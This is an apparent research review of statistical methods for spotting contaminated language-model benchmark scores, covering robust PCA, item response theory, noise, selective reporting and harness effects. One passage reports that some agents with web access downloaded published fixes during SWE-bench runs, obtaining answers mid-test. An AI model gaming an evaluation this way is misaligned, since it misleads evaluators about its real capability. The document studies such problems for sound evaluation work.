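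Rahmani and Li (2021), in *Closed-Form, Provable, and Robust PCA via Leverage Statistics and Innovation Search*, list sensitivity to structured outliers as one of the main weaknesses of earlier methods. They score each column by its leverage, the same quantity as the weight in the definition of incoherence. A column with its own pattern has a leverage near 1, but when p columns share a pattern, each has a leverage of only about 1/p, so a large group is still harder to notice than a single outlier.

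Outlier pursuit can correctly flag a model or benchmark as unusual without showing why. A model could stand out because its developer trained it on test sets, because it specialises in code, or because someone tested it with different software. If only one benchmark in the suite tests chess, outlier pursuit may flag it, just as PCP does. Outlier pursuit also doesn't estimate the effect of memorisation. Xu and colleagues explain that when every entry in a column may be wrong, there is nothing left from which to recover the true values. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which models to investigate than for correcting their scores.

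### Assuming that most items are clean

Psychologists and exam boards have studied a closely related problem, called differential item functioning, for decades. It occurs when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering a test item correctly. With language models, one group could be a single developer's models, and the biased items could be those that leaked into that developer's training data.

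Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write the logit of the chance that a member of the affected group answers item j correctly as

aⱼθ + dⱼ + γⱼ

where θ is the person's ability, aⱼ the item's loading, dⱼ its easiness and γⱼ the bias. For the other group, γⱼ is zero. Adding a constant c to the ability of everyone in the affected group and subtracting aⱼc from each γⱼ changes none of the probabilities. The answers therefore can't show whether the group is more able or the items favour it.

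The usual solution is an anchor, an item that the analyst assumes to be unbiased. Wallin and Huang give an example where that assumption is wrong. Five items have equal loadings and true biases of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who uses the fifth item as the anchor estimates the biases as −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and overestimates the group's average ability by 0.8. The three unbiased items therefore appear biased against the group.

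Without a trusted anchor, one can choose the c that minimises the sum of the absolute biases. When the loadings are equal, this c is the median of the biases, which in the example is 0, the correct value. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the method finds the true biases if the loadings are equal and more than half of the items are clean. With unequal loadings, items with large loadings get more weight, as strong models do in the condition for PCP.

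The clean-majority assumption is nearly the same as PCP's majority limit because both methods penalise absolute deviations. The test-item model does not penalise a change in the group's ability, so its limit is exactly half. PCP also penalises a larger L, which raises its limit slightly above half.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption on practical grounds. Exam boards want to find a small number of biased items that experts can revise or remove, which is feasible only if most items are fair. That reasoning doesn't carry over to public benchmarks, where no one controls which items end up in training data. *Infini-gram mini* reports that, in DCLM-baseline, more than 10% of the items were contaminated for 7 of 24 benchmarks, and at most 3.2% for the other 17. For models trained on that dataset, most benchmarks, and most items within each benchmark, are plausibly clean. But *The State and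 Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found contamination in most of its tests of multilingual benchmarks, so the assumption would probably fail for those benchmarks.

Comparing many developers at once requires a stronger condition, that most of the suite is uncontaminated for each developer's models. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which extends the approach to ranking many countries in international school tests, similarly requires the biases to be sparse within each country, and acknowledges that this may not always hold. A developer that prepared for most of the suite would violate the condition, even if all the others had clean data.

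Some conclusions don't need the assumption. When loadings are equal, the difference between two items' biases doesn't depend on c, so an analyst can establish that a developer's models do unusually well on one benchmark relative to another, but not whether the first score is too high or the second too low. Wallin and Huang also describe a 2022 Bayesian model for exams with leaked questions, which sorts both test-takers and items into hidden classes. This structure suits a block of contaminated models and benchmarks, but this kind of Bayesian model still needs an assumption to separate leaked items from a real difference in ability. When the loadings are the same for all groups, a single item known to be clean would be enough to fix the scale. The most obvious candidate is a question written after a model's training ended.

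## Sampling error, score ceilings and right-or-wrong answers

The theorems on exact recovery assume that every score equals its entry in L wherever S is zero. Real scores never match L exactly, because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions and a model's answers vary from run to run. The resulting errors are often as large as the gains from memorisation.

### How large a gain has to be

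Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions. If a model would answer a share p of that pool correctly, its score on n independent items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error from sampling items is 8.4 percentage points on a 30-item test, the length of the AIME mathematics competition, and 2.0 points on a 500-item test.

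Suppose a model with 70% accuracy memorises the answers to 10% of a 500-item test. It would have answered 35 of those 50 items correctly anyway, so it gains 15 right answers, or 3 points. A model with 95% accuracy that memorises the same share gains only 0.5 points. In general, memorising a share f of an n-item test raises the score of a model with accuracy p by f(1 − p), which is f√(n(1 − p)/p) standard errors.

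| True accuracy | Gain from memorising 10% of items | Standard error on 500 items | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but the gain from memorised items shrinks faster. Contamination is therefore hardest to detect on benchmarks that models have nearly solved, where it also distorts scores the least.

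The logit transform doesn't solve this problem, because it enlarges the noise near the ceiling along with the gain. A model that solves 29 of 30 AIME problems instead of 28 moves up by 0.73 logits, while a model that solves 16 instead of 15 moves up by 0.13. One lucky answer near the ceiling looks more than five times as large as one near the middle, and PCP is more likely to put it in S. Dividing each residual by its own standard error would correct for this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos record the number of problems in each benchmark, so an analyst could do this with their data.

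The formula overstates the relevant error in one respect, because all models answer the same items. If the sample happens to be hard, every score falls and L can absorb the change as a lower benchmark average. Only the part of the error that differs between models looks like memorisation. If different models' results on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, that part is 1.4 points on 500 items instead of 2.0.

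The formula understates the error when items come in related groups. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points for one model by treating the 2,500 items as independent, and 1.62 points after allowing for the groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

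Differences between runs of the same model, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos put at 1 to 3 points, add to the noise in a published score. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. In that re-analysis, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

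A low-rank fit also has errors. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores, so a 3-point memorisation effect is smaller than a typical prediction error. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be 6.8 points, and about one of 2,604 clean scores would exceed its prediction by 23 points or more. If 23 points were the threshold for suspicion, a model with 70% accuracy without memorisation would have to memorise 77% of a benchmark to reach it. A model with 95% accuracy could not reach it, because memorisation could add at most 5 points.

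If the only error were the 2.0 points from sampling 500 items, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate would be about 7 points. Error in the low-rank fit is therefore a bigger obstacle than test length. Real prediction errors probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, which would push the threshold above 23 points.

### Stable principal component pursuit

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, make room for noise by relaxing PCP's requirement that L + S equal M exactly:

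minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to ‖M − L − S‖ ≤ δ

In this section, ‖·‖ without a subscript is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and δ is an upper limit on the noise measured in this way. The weight λ is the same as in PCP. Under the conditions of the main recovery theorem, the estimates L̂ and Ŝ satisfy, with high probability,

‖L̂ − L‖² + ‖Ŝ − S‖² ≤ C n₁n₂ δ²

where C is a constant. Small noise therefore can't cause an arbitrarily large error, and the error vanishes as the noise does.

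The bound is far too loose to be useful for test scores. For an n × n table, the proof limits the square root of the left-hand side to (8√5 n + √2)δ. With 100 models, 100 benchmarks and a typical noise of 2 points per score, δ is 200, and the bound permits a typical error of about 3,600 points per score. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their bound is too large by a factor of n. The method does much better in simulations. On 200 × 200 tables of rank ten with 20% of entries corrupted, its error in L and S was about twice that of an idealised method given the support of S and the singular vectors of L.

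Even a much tighter bound on the total error would not identify contaminated entries. Suppose that ‖Ŝ − S‖ is at most 200 in the 100 × 100 table. Every entry of Ŝ could be wrong by 2 points, or 100 entries could be wrong by 20 points and the rest exactly right. In both cases the squared errors sum to 40,000, which is 200². In the second case, the method could have reported 100 memorisation effects of 20 points that do not exist, or missed 100 real ones.

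Which entries end up in S depends on a threshold. In their simulations, Zhou and colleagues solve an equivalent problem that penalises the squared mismatch. With their settings, a score enters S if it differs from the fitted L by more than √2 times the standard deviation of the noise. Normally distributed noise exceeds that limit in 16% of entries, so a 100 × 100 table with no contamination would have about 1,600 nonzero entries in S even if L were exactly right.

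*Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses a higher threshold in its simulations, 2√(log n) standard deviations, which is 8.6 points for n = 100 and a noise standard deviation of 2 points. This threshold would produce about one false entry in every five or six such tables, but it would miss every memorisation effect below 8.6 points and understate larger ones by the same amount.

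Chen and colleagues also prove much better error bounds, including one for the largest error in any entry of L. But unlike the theorem for noise-free tables, their proof assumes that positive and negative spikes are equally likely, whereas memorisation effects are all positive.

They give an example in which 5% of scores, at random positions, are 10 points too high and the noise is 2 points. This pattern is the sum of a uniform rise of 0.5 points, which has rank one, and deviations that average zero. The method can put the uniform rise in L, which makes all models look slightly more capable than they are. In a simulation with positive spikes five times as large as the noise, the method recovered approximately the true L plus the uniform rise, instead of the true L. An error of half a point would hardly affect the search for contaminated scores, but the error would grow with the share of scores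 that are contaminated.

### Bounds on single entries

Farias, Li and Peng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Entrywise Anomaly Detection for Low-Rank Matrices with Sub-Exponential Noise*, directly address the problem of locating anomalies. Their table records the sales of each product in each shop, and the anomalies are products with unusually low sales, for instance because staff have not shelved them. They first compute the ordinary rank-r approximation of the table, ignoring anomalies, and prove a bound on its error in every entry. They then estimate the probability that each entry is anomalous and select as many entries as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below a chosen limit. As the table grows, the detection rate approaches that of an ideal method that knows the true L and how anomalies arise.

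Memorisation doesn't fit well with the assumptions that anomalies fall at random positions and multiply the expected entry by the same factor everywhere. Memorising a given share of a benchmark raises the score most where it would otherwise have been low.

The entrywise bound also grows with κ⁴, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of L. For the first two components of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's complete block of 42 models and four benchmarks, κ is about 3.5 and κ⁴ about 158. When scores are noisy, a dominant general factor makes the second factor harder to estimate, although it does not affect the guarantees of the noise-free theorems. Errors in the second factor then appear as residuals for models with unusual strengths.

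### An ambiguity that longer tests cannot remove

Agarwal, Negahban and Wainwright (2011), in *Noisy matrix decomposition via convex relaxation*, replace incoherence with a weaker condition, that no entry of L is larger than A in absolute value. For noise with standard deviation σ, rank r and s spikes, they bound the total squared error in L and S by a constant times

σ²r(n₁ + n₂) + σ²s log(n₁n₂) + A²s

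The first term is the error in estimating the factors from noisy data, and the second is the error in finding the spikes among the noise. The third term doesn't depend on the noise. For a centred 84 × 133 table of rank two with a noise of 2 points, 100 spikes and an A of 20 points, the three terms are about 1,700, 3,700 and 40,000.

The third term comes from cases where L and S cancel. Suppose one model is 20 points weaker than the others on five benchmarks, and memorisation adds 20 points to each of those scores. Its scores then look the same as those of an ordinary model with no contamination. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, no method can have a much smaller worst-case error under their assumptions. Incoherence excludes this example, but a real model could well have such a weakness. Adding items to every benchmark reduces σ and the first two terms but leaves the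 third unchanged.

Their guarantee also requires a very large penalty on S. With the numbers above, a score could enter S only if it differed from its value in L by more than 178 points, which is impossible for percentages. An analyst would have to choose a much smaller penalty and do without the guarantee.

### Tables of right and wrong answers

Sampling error takes a different form in an item-level score matrix, where each entry is 1 or 0. Suppose each of 84 models has a 70% chance of answering each of 10,000 items correctly. The matrix of probabilities has rank one, but the matrix of results almost certainly has rank 84. Each right answer is 0.3 above the model's probability, and each wrong answer is 0.7 below it. If L contained the true probabilities, all 840,000 entries of S would have to be nonzero.

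PCP would favour an L that predicts the majority result over one that holds the true probabilities, because the sum of absolute deviations is smaller. With the default λ of 0.01, the objective value is about 4,170 when every entry of L is 0.7 and 3,437 when every entry is 1. In the second split, all models appear perfect and the 30% of answers that are wrong go into S as negative spikes. If the chance of success were 30% instead, a table of zeros would give a lower objective value than the true probabilities. Every right answer would then be a positive spike, and an analyst would suspect memorisation wherever a model solved a hard item.

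### A logistic model with a sparse shift

Item response theory, the standard statistical theory of testing, avoids this problem by applying the low-rank structure to the probabilities instead of the results. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, write the log-odds of a right answer by model i on item j as

xᵢⱼ = aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ

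where θᵢ is the model's ability, aⱼ the item's loading and bⱼ its easiness. The table X of these values has rank at most two. Qu and colleagues fitted the model to the results of 2,211 language models on up to 12,032 items, so the size of such tables is no obstacle.

Their model has no term for contamination. Adding a shift sᵢⱼ that is zero for most entries gives a logistic counterpart of robust PCA:

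pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(xᵢⱼ + sᵢⱼ)))

A shift of 3 raises the probability of a right answer from 5% to 51%, or from 70% to 98%. One can estimate X and S together by minimising a penalised negative log-likelihood:

−Σ [yᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)] + λ₁‖X‖∗ + λ₂‖S‖₁

Here yᵢⱼ is the observed result, and the sum measures how badly the probabilities fit the results. The two penalties have the same roles as in PCP, and the objective is still convex.

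The penalty weight λ₂ determines which answers receive a shift. If p is the probability of a right answer without a shift, raising sᵢⱼ slightly above zero for a right answer improves the fit at a rate of 1 − p and increases the penalty at a rate of λ₂. The shift is therefore positive only if p is below 1 − λ₂, and it raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.95, a right answer at p = 0.01 receives a shift of 1.65, which raises the probability to 5%. If λ₂ is 1 or more, every entry of S is zero. Without a penalty, the best shift for a right answer would be infinite.

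The size of a shift therefore depends on the penalty and the fitted probability, not on how strongly the model memorised the item, so for single answers S only shows which results were surprising.

S also does little to protect X from memorised answers. A right answer pulls the estimate of xᵢⱼ upwards with a force of 1 − p, which is always below 1. With λ₂ = 0.95, the shift only caps that force at 0.95. A lower λ₂ would protect X better but would flag many more ordinary answers.

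*Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (Itaya and Hayashi, 2025) changes the measure of fit to deal with careless answers and lucky guesses. One version weights each test-taker's results by their probability raised to a power β, so improbable results count for less. In simulations, this estimated item difficulties better than existing methods under a range of conditions.

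The approach may not suit very long tests. On 10,000 items, the log-probabilities of two models' results could easily differ by 100. With β = 0.1, one model would then count about 22,000 times as much as the other. Each weight also applies to all of a model's results, so it can't single out a few memorised items.

### Surprising answers that arise by chance

*DualEval* fits a logistic model of this kind without a sparse shift, and then looks for surprising answers in the standardised residuals:

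(y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

For a right answer, the standardised residual is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the predicted probability of a right answer. It is 4.4 at p = 0.05 but only 0.65 at p = 0.7, so a memorised answer to an easy item does not stand out.

A residual of 4.4 is much less remarkable for a right-or-wrong answer than for a normally distributed variable. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that many standard deviations about once in 150,000 cases, but a right answer with a probability of 5% has the same residual and happens once in 20. Among 1,000 clean entries with p = 0.05, about 50 will be right by chance. If a model had memorised the answers to 10 of those items, about 60 would be right, all with the same residual. Flagging them all as memorised would be wrong about five times out of six.

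Memorisation is much easier to detect in a group of items that the analyst picked in advance, for example because a search found them on a public web page. A model with a 70% chance on each of 50 such items would get 35 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If it memorised all 50, it would get 15 more right, which is 4.6 standard deviations above that average. The same 15 answers would raise the overall score on a 500-item test by only 1.5 standard errors.

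### What repeated answers add

*DualEval* uses one answer per model and item, and its discussion of limitations suggests collecting several to separate capability from chance variation. Miller's analysis shows how much this would reduce the variance of a benchmark score. One part of that variance comes from differences between questions in the model's chance of success, and the other comes from the randomness of each answer given that chance. Averaging K answers per question divides only the second part by K. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

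The benefit for single items is larger. A model with a 5% chance of answering an item correctly will get at least five of ten attempts right only about 6 times in 100,000. Among 1,000 such entries, the expected number of false alarms falls from 50 with one attempt each to 0.06 with this test. A well-memorised answer should be right nearly every time.

This calculation assumes that the fitted probability of 5% is correct for each model and item. Suppose instead that in 50 of the 1,000 entries the model reliably answers correctly because it learned the relevant material from ordinary training text, and that in the other 950 it never succeeds. With one answer per item, this also produces 50 successes and looks the same as luck. Sampling ten answers per item would rule out luck, but it wouldn't show whether the 50 reliable successes came from memorised test items or from knowledge that the low-rank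 part fails to predict.

The repeated answers also have to vary. Developers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model then gives its most likely answer almost every time, so a 55% chance of success on a true-or-false question becomes near-certain success. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In an example with true-or-false questions, lowering it removes the randomness of individual answers but triples the variance between questions.

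When a model answers multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, an analyst with access to its output probabilities can avoid sampling by reading off the probability it gives to the correct option. A table of these probabilities on the logit scale has none of the noise of right-or-wrong results, so it suits PCP much better.

### Sparse links between items

Some models in item response theory have a low-rank and a sparse part but can't mark contaminated entries. Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Fused Latent and Graphical Model for Multivariate Binary Data*, give the probability of a person's full set of answers x, a list of zeros and ones for J items, as proportional to

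exp(½ xᵀ(L + S)x)

L and S each have one row and one column per item. L describes how answers depend on each other through a few shared abilities. A nonzero off-diagonal entry of S links two items directly, so that a right answer to one changes the odds of a right answer to the other, even among people of equal ability. The exact likelihood would require summing over all 2ᴶ possible sets of answers, so the fit uses the probability of each answer given the person's other answers.

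In language models, such a link could mean that two items leaked through the same web page, since models trained on that page would tend to answer both correctly. Two questions about the same DROP passage could also be linked without any contamination. S would not identify the models responsible in either case, whereas each shift sᵢⱼ in the logistic model belongs to one model and one item.

The number of possible links also grows quickly with the number of items. A benchmark with 500 items has 124,750 pairs of items, and a matrix with 84 models provides only 84 sets of answers to estimate their links from. The method treats these sets as independent, which is doubtful for models that share a developer or training data.

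## Missing scores and isolated deviations with other causes

Most cells of a public score matrix are empty, so an analyst may have nothing to compare a suspicious score with. The available scores come from tests run under different conditions, and these differences can raise a single score by 10 points or more without any memorisation.

### Where the published scores come from

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a matrix in which 23.3% of the cells contain a score. They attribute roughly four in five of these scores to the model provider's own materials and the rest to leaderboards and aggregators, but elsewhere in the paper they say that about half come from outside the model's own provider. Both figures could be right if the first includes scores that developers published for competitors' models, which release announcements often list for comparison.

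The missing scores are far from random because popular models and popular benchmarks have many more scores than the rest. Requiring 12 scores per benchmark instead of 8 leaves only 81 of the 133 benchmarks, and 61 models. If the 2,604 scores were spread at random, a typical benchmark would have about 20, and only two or three would have fewer than 12. Developers also tend to test newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. If two groups of models had no benchmark in common, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether the newer group was more capable or its benchmarks were easier.

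When several sources report the same score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep the one in the release announcement if there is one. This is reasonable for predicting published scores, but it discards independent results that could expose an inflated score. Such results are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.2% of nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups.

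A leaderboard that runs its own tests can avoid most of these problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used such a leaderboard, with 4,576 models, of which only 181 had incomplete results. The missing results had no apparent relation to a model's size, date or performance.

### The theorem for incomplete matrices

PCP can handle gaps if L + S has to match M only where there is a score:

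minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M on the observed entries

Candès and colleagues prove a version of their main theorem for this problem. For an n × n table, they assume that:

- L meets the same conditions on incoherence and rank as in the theorem for complete tables.
- The table has scores in 10% of its cells, and every set of that many positions is equally likely.
- Each observed score is corrupted independently with the same probability, which is below some fixed constant.

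PCP with λ = 1/√(0.1n) then recovers all of L exactly with high probability, including the unobserved entries. Candès and colleagues say that similar results hold for other large enough fractions. Replacing 0.1 with 0.233 gives a λ of 0.18 for the 84 × 133 matrix, about twice the value for a complete table.

The second assumption clearly fails for public scores. *Low-rank Matrix Recovery from Errors and Erasures* (2011) guarantees recovery with gaps and errors at any positions, but only if each row and column contains few enough of them. For a rank-two table with 84 models, a simple version of this condition allows about one per row and column, whereas a benchmark with scores for only eight of those models has 76 gaps.

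### How selective reporting distorts the fit

Suppose Models E to I are equally able and would each average 50 on Benchmarks 5 to 8. On Benchmarks 5 to 7, a single test gives either 45 or 55, depending on luck and the test settings. Benchmark 8 is so long that every model scores 50. The developers of Models E to H publish a score on Benchmarks 5 to 7 only when it is 55. An independent laboratory tests Model I repeatedly and publishes all four averages.

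| | Benchmark 5 | Benchmark 6 | Benchmark 7 | Benchmark 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 55 | 55 | – | 50 |
| Model F | 55 | – | 55 | 50 |
| Model G | – | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Model H | 55 | 55 | – | 50 |
| Model I | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model H would have scored 45 on Benchmark 5, but memorised answers added 10 points, which is why its developer published the result.

The rank-one fit with the smallest total absolute residual reproduces every score of Models E to H exactly, so Model H's memorisation effect leaves no residual. Model I, the only model with complete and honest reporting, looks less able than the others because its scores are averages and theirs are best results. Its predicted score on Benchmark 8 is 45.5, which leaves a positive residual of 4.5, the only residual in the table.

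Real scores probably reflect some selection. *GardenBench* (2026) cites earlier work showing that providers often publish their own evaluations selectively, and notes that outside researchers have sometimes found lower scores than a model's creators reported. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports that Meta tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and submitted one that differed substantially from the public model. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 2 points, and publishes the best score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average.

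Selecting the top model on a leaderboard has a similar effect even when all scores are public, because that model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that this inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks.

Some statistical methods handle data in which the chance of seeing an entry depends on its value. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019) estimates each entry's chance of being visible from the pattern of gaps, so that an analyst can give more weight to the kinds of scores that developers rarely publish. This doesn't help in the example above, because the developers never publish a 45 and there is no such score to weight. *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities* (2021) proves that its estimator approaches the true table as the data grow if each entry's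 chance of being visible depends only on its own value, but a developer's decision to publish a score probably also depends on how competitors scored.

Accurate predictions of hidden benchmark scores do not rule out selection bias, because researchers can check them only against results that someone chose to publish. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on artificial tables, including some whose gaps depended on the missing values, and applied it to benchmark scores. Its predictions for those scores still have this limitation, as does BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points.

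### Scores with too few neighbours

When a benchmark has few scores, the low-rank part can fit some or all of a spike in them. Suppose an analyst already knows each model's abilities on two factors from other benchmarks. Fitting a new benchmark then requires estimating three numbers, an average and two loadings. If only three models have scores on it, the fit will normally reproduce all three exactly, even if one is heavily inflated.

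A least-squares fit absorbs a smaller part of the spike when there are more scores, on average three divided by the number of scores. A 20-point memorisation effect therefore leaves an average residual of 12.5 points on a benchmark with eight scores and 19.3 points on one with 84. The same applies when fitting a model's three parameters. If the model has 15 scores, a 20-point effect leaves an average residual of 16 points.

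PCP on raw percentages can also make the opposite mistake and put ordinary scores into S. Suppose every model scores 50 on every benchmark, with no contamination. In Y, the certificate that proves a split optimal, each benchmark's column must add up to √(84/133), or 0.79. Y must be zero wherever a score is missing, and its other entries can't exceed λ, which is 0.18. A benchmark therefore needs at least five scores, and by the same argument a model needs at least eight. With fewer, PCP puts part of the ordinary scores into S. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix meets both requirements, with at least 8 scores per benchmark and 15 per model, but that alone doesn't guarantee a correct split.

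It helps to judge each residual by how well the rest of the matrix supports the prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a separate model to estimate the reliability of each prediction from factors such as the number of scores in the row and column, the most closely correlated benchmark, and the disagreement between several prediction methods. The median error was 1.8 points for the most reliable fifth of predictions. A residual of 10 points is much more remarkable among those predictions than in a part of the matrix with few scores.

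### Different test conditions

A harness is the software that presents a test to a model and processes its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another because the testers used different harnesses. This 15-point gap is about as large as the memorisation effect in the MBPP experiment.

In tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, the harness also supplies tools and controls what stays in the conversation. Several comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with a minimal harness and 63.7% with its developer's harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when its developer's harness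 replaced a public one.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons rest on single runs. They tested seven models with three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as repeating a run with the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

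They also found clear exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode harness than with the other two, apparently because OpenCode does not continue answers that reach the output limit. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with the minimal harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in whether runs solved a task, but one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one harness than with the others.

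In robust PCA, L can absorb a change that affects every model equally, but a gain for a single model looks like memorisation.

On short tests, ordinary variation between runs can be just as large. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The model scored 73% on the first run and 87% on a repeat run with identical settings, and the difference came from two tasks.

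Prompts, reasoning budgets (how much a model may write before answering) and benchmark versions also differ. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use one main setting per model where possible, but fill some gaps with scores from another version of the benchmark if it has the same scale. A model that took an easier version or had a larger reasoning budget than usual could have a positive residual for that reason alone.

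Testing these explanations requires running the suspected model and several others on the same items under the same conditions. A residual caused by the original conditions should disappear, while a memorisation effect should mostly remain. Published reports often lack the details needed to reconstruct the original test. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the maximum output length. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and independent evaluators, the independent evaluators had provided 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers none.

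### Answers found during the test and grading errors

An agent can also look up the answer while it takes the test. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. A harness can leak answers too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions a report that one of τ-bench's official agents loads worked examples that overlap with the test set.

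In both cases, real test items inflate the score, but the model's training data may be clean. Logs of the agent's actions can reveal a lookup. The advantage should also vanish when the model takes the test offline without the examples, whereas a memorised answer would still be available to it.

Grading errors can produce negative or positive residuals. Batzner and colleagues compared official results for Pythia, an older family of models, with their own reproduction. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers were empty and scored zero, while the reproduced answers scored low but above zero. A fault like this normally makes residuals negative, but if it affects most models, the few with correctly graded answers will have positive residuals.

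Reading the stored answers and grading them again would show whether grading caused the deviation. If the answers are correct, grading is not the cause. Many public sources provide only the final score, so an analyst may have to rerun the test to get any answers.

### Narrow skills

A model can be unusually good at one kind of task because its developer trained it for that task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single capability scale, leaves out systems that are heavily optimised for a particular benchmark because their capability estimates could be unrepresentative. PCP tends to put such a strength in S if only one benchmark tests the skill, as in the earlier chess example.

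Missing scores make skills look narrower than they are. A model might be equally strong on five chess tests, but if its developer published only one of the results, its strength would look like an isolated spike. High scores on the other four would be evidence of a real skill, unless those tests were also in the model's training data. Low scores on them would be weaker evidence of memorisation, because a gain can extend to new items without reaching related benchmarks, as with MuSR. New items of the same kind are therefore a better check, because a real skill should raise the score on them too and memorised answers should not.

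### Items that change difficulty in translation

A model that has memorised an English item should lose its advantage when the item is translated. But translation also changes the difficulty of many items, so a lower score on the translated version is not enough to show memorisation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models on translated versions of two benchmarks. They used the items with the most stable difficulty as anchors, to allow for some languages being harder overall.

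Relative difficulty differed significantly from English for 48.3% of the tested items in the mathematics test MGSM and 31.8% of those in a multilingual version of MMLU. The average difference across both benchmarks was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, and about 38 points among the items that differed significantly.

Dhar and colleagues attribute these changes to translation, but they did not check the models' training data. Memorised English items could account for part of the effect, but would not easily explain why the share of affected MGSM items ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, because each comparison used the same English results. The highest shares were for Swahili and Telugu, whose item difficulties also agreed least with the others.

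An analyst can compare the same item across models to tell the two causes apart. If the translation made the item harder, nearly all models should do worse on it than their general ability in that language predicts. If memorisation made the English version easier, only models that had seen that version should show the drop. Like the methods that assume a clean majority, this comparison fails when most of the models had seen the English item.

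## How well residuals find known contamination

Public scores are a poor test of a detection method because outsiders rarely know which scores memorisation has raised. Researchers have instead altered test results themselves or used exam data in which investigators had identified likely cheats. Residuals work well for finding isolated, very surprising answers, especially when the expected results come from clean data. None of the experiments below tests PCP on language models that had memorised test items.

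### Flipped answers

*DualEval* covers 18 frontier models and three groups of items scored right or wrong: 300 on coding, 200 on mathematics and 300 on other specialist knowledge. Its logistic model gives each language model one ability per group and gives each item a difficulty and a loading. To imitate contamination, the researchers changed between 0.5% and 5% of the results from wrong to right. They then ranked all entries by standardised residual, with the most surprising successes first.

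AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped entry ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, also depends on how rare the flipped entries are. At any point in the ranking, precision is the share of entries up to that point that are flipped, and recall is the share of all flipped entries found by then. AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall. A random order has an AUPRC equal to the share of entries that are flipped, so it is 0.005 if 0.5% are flipped.

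A high AUROC can come with many false alarms. In the coding group, 27 of the 5,400 results (0.5%) are flipped. With an AUROC of 0.995, a flipped entry ranks on average below 0.5% of the other 5,373 entries, or about 27. Reaching a typical flipped entry could therefore mean checking about as many false alarms as real cases.

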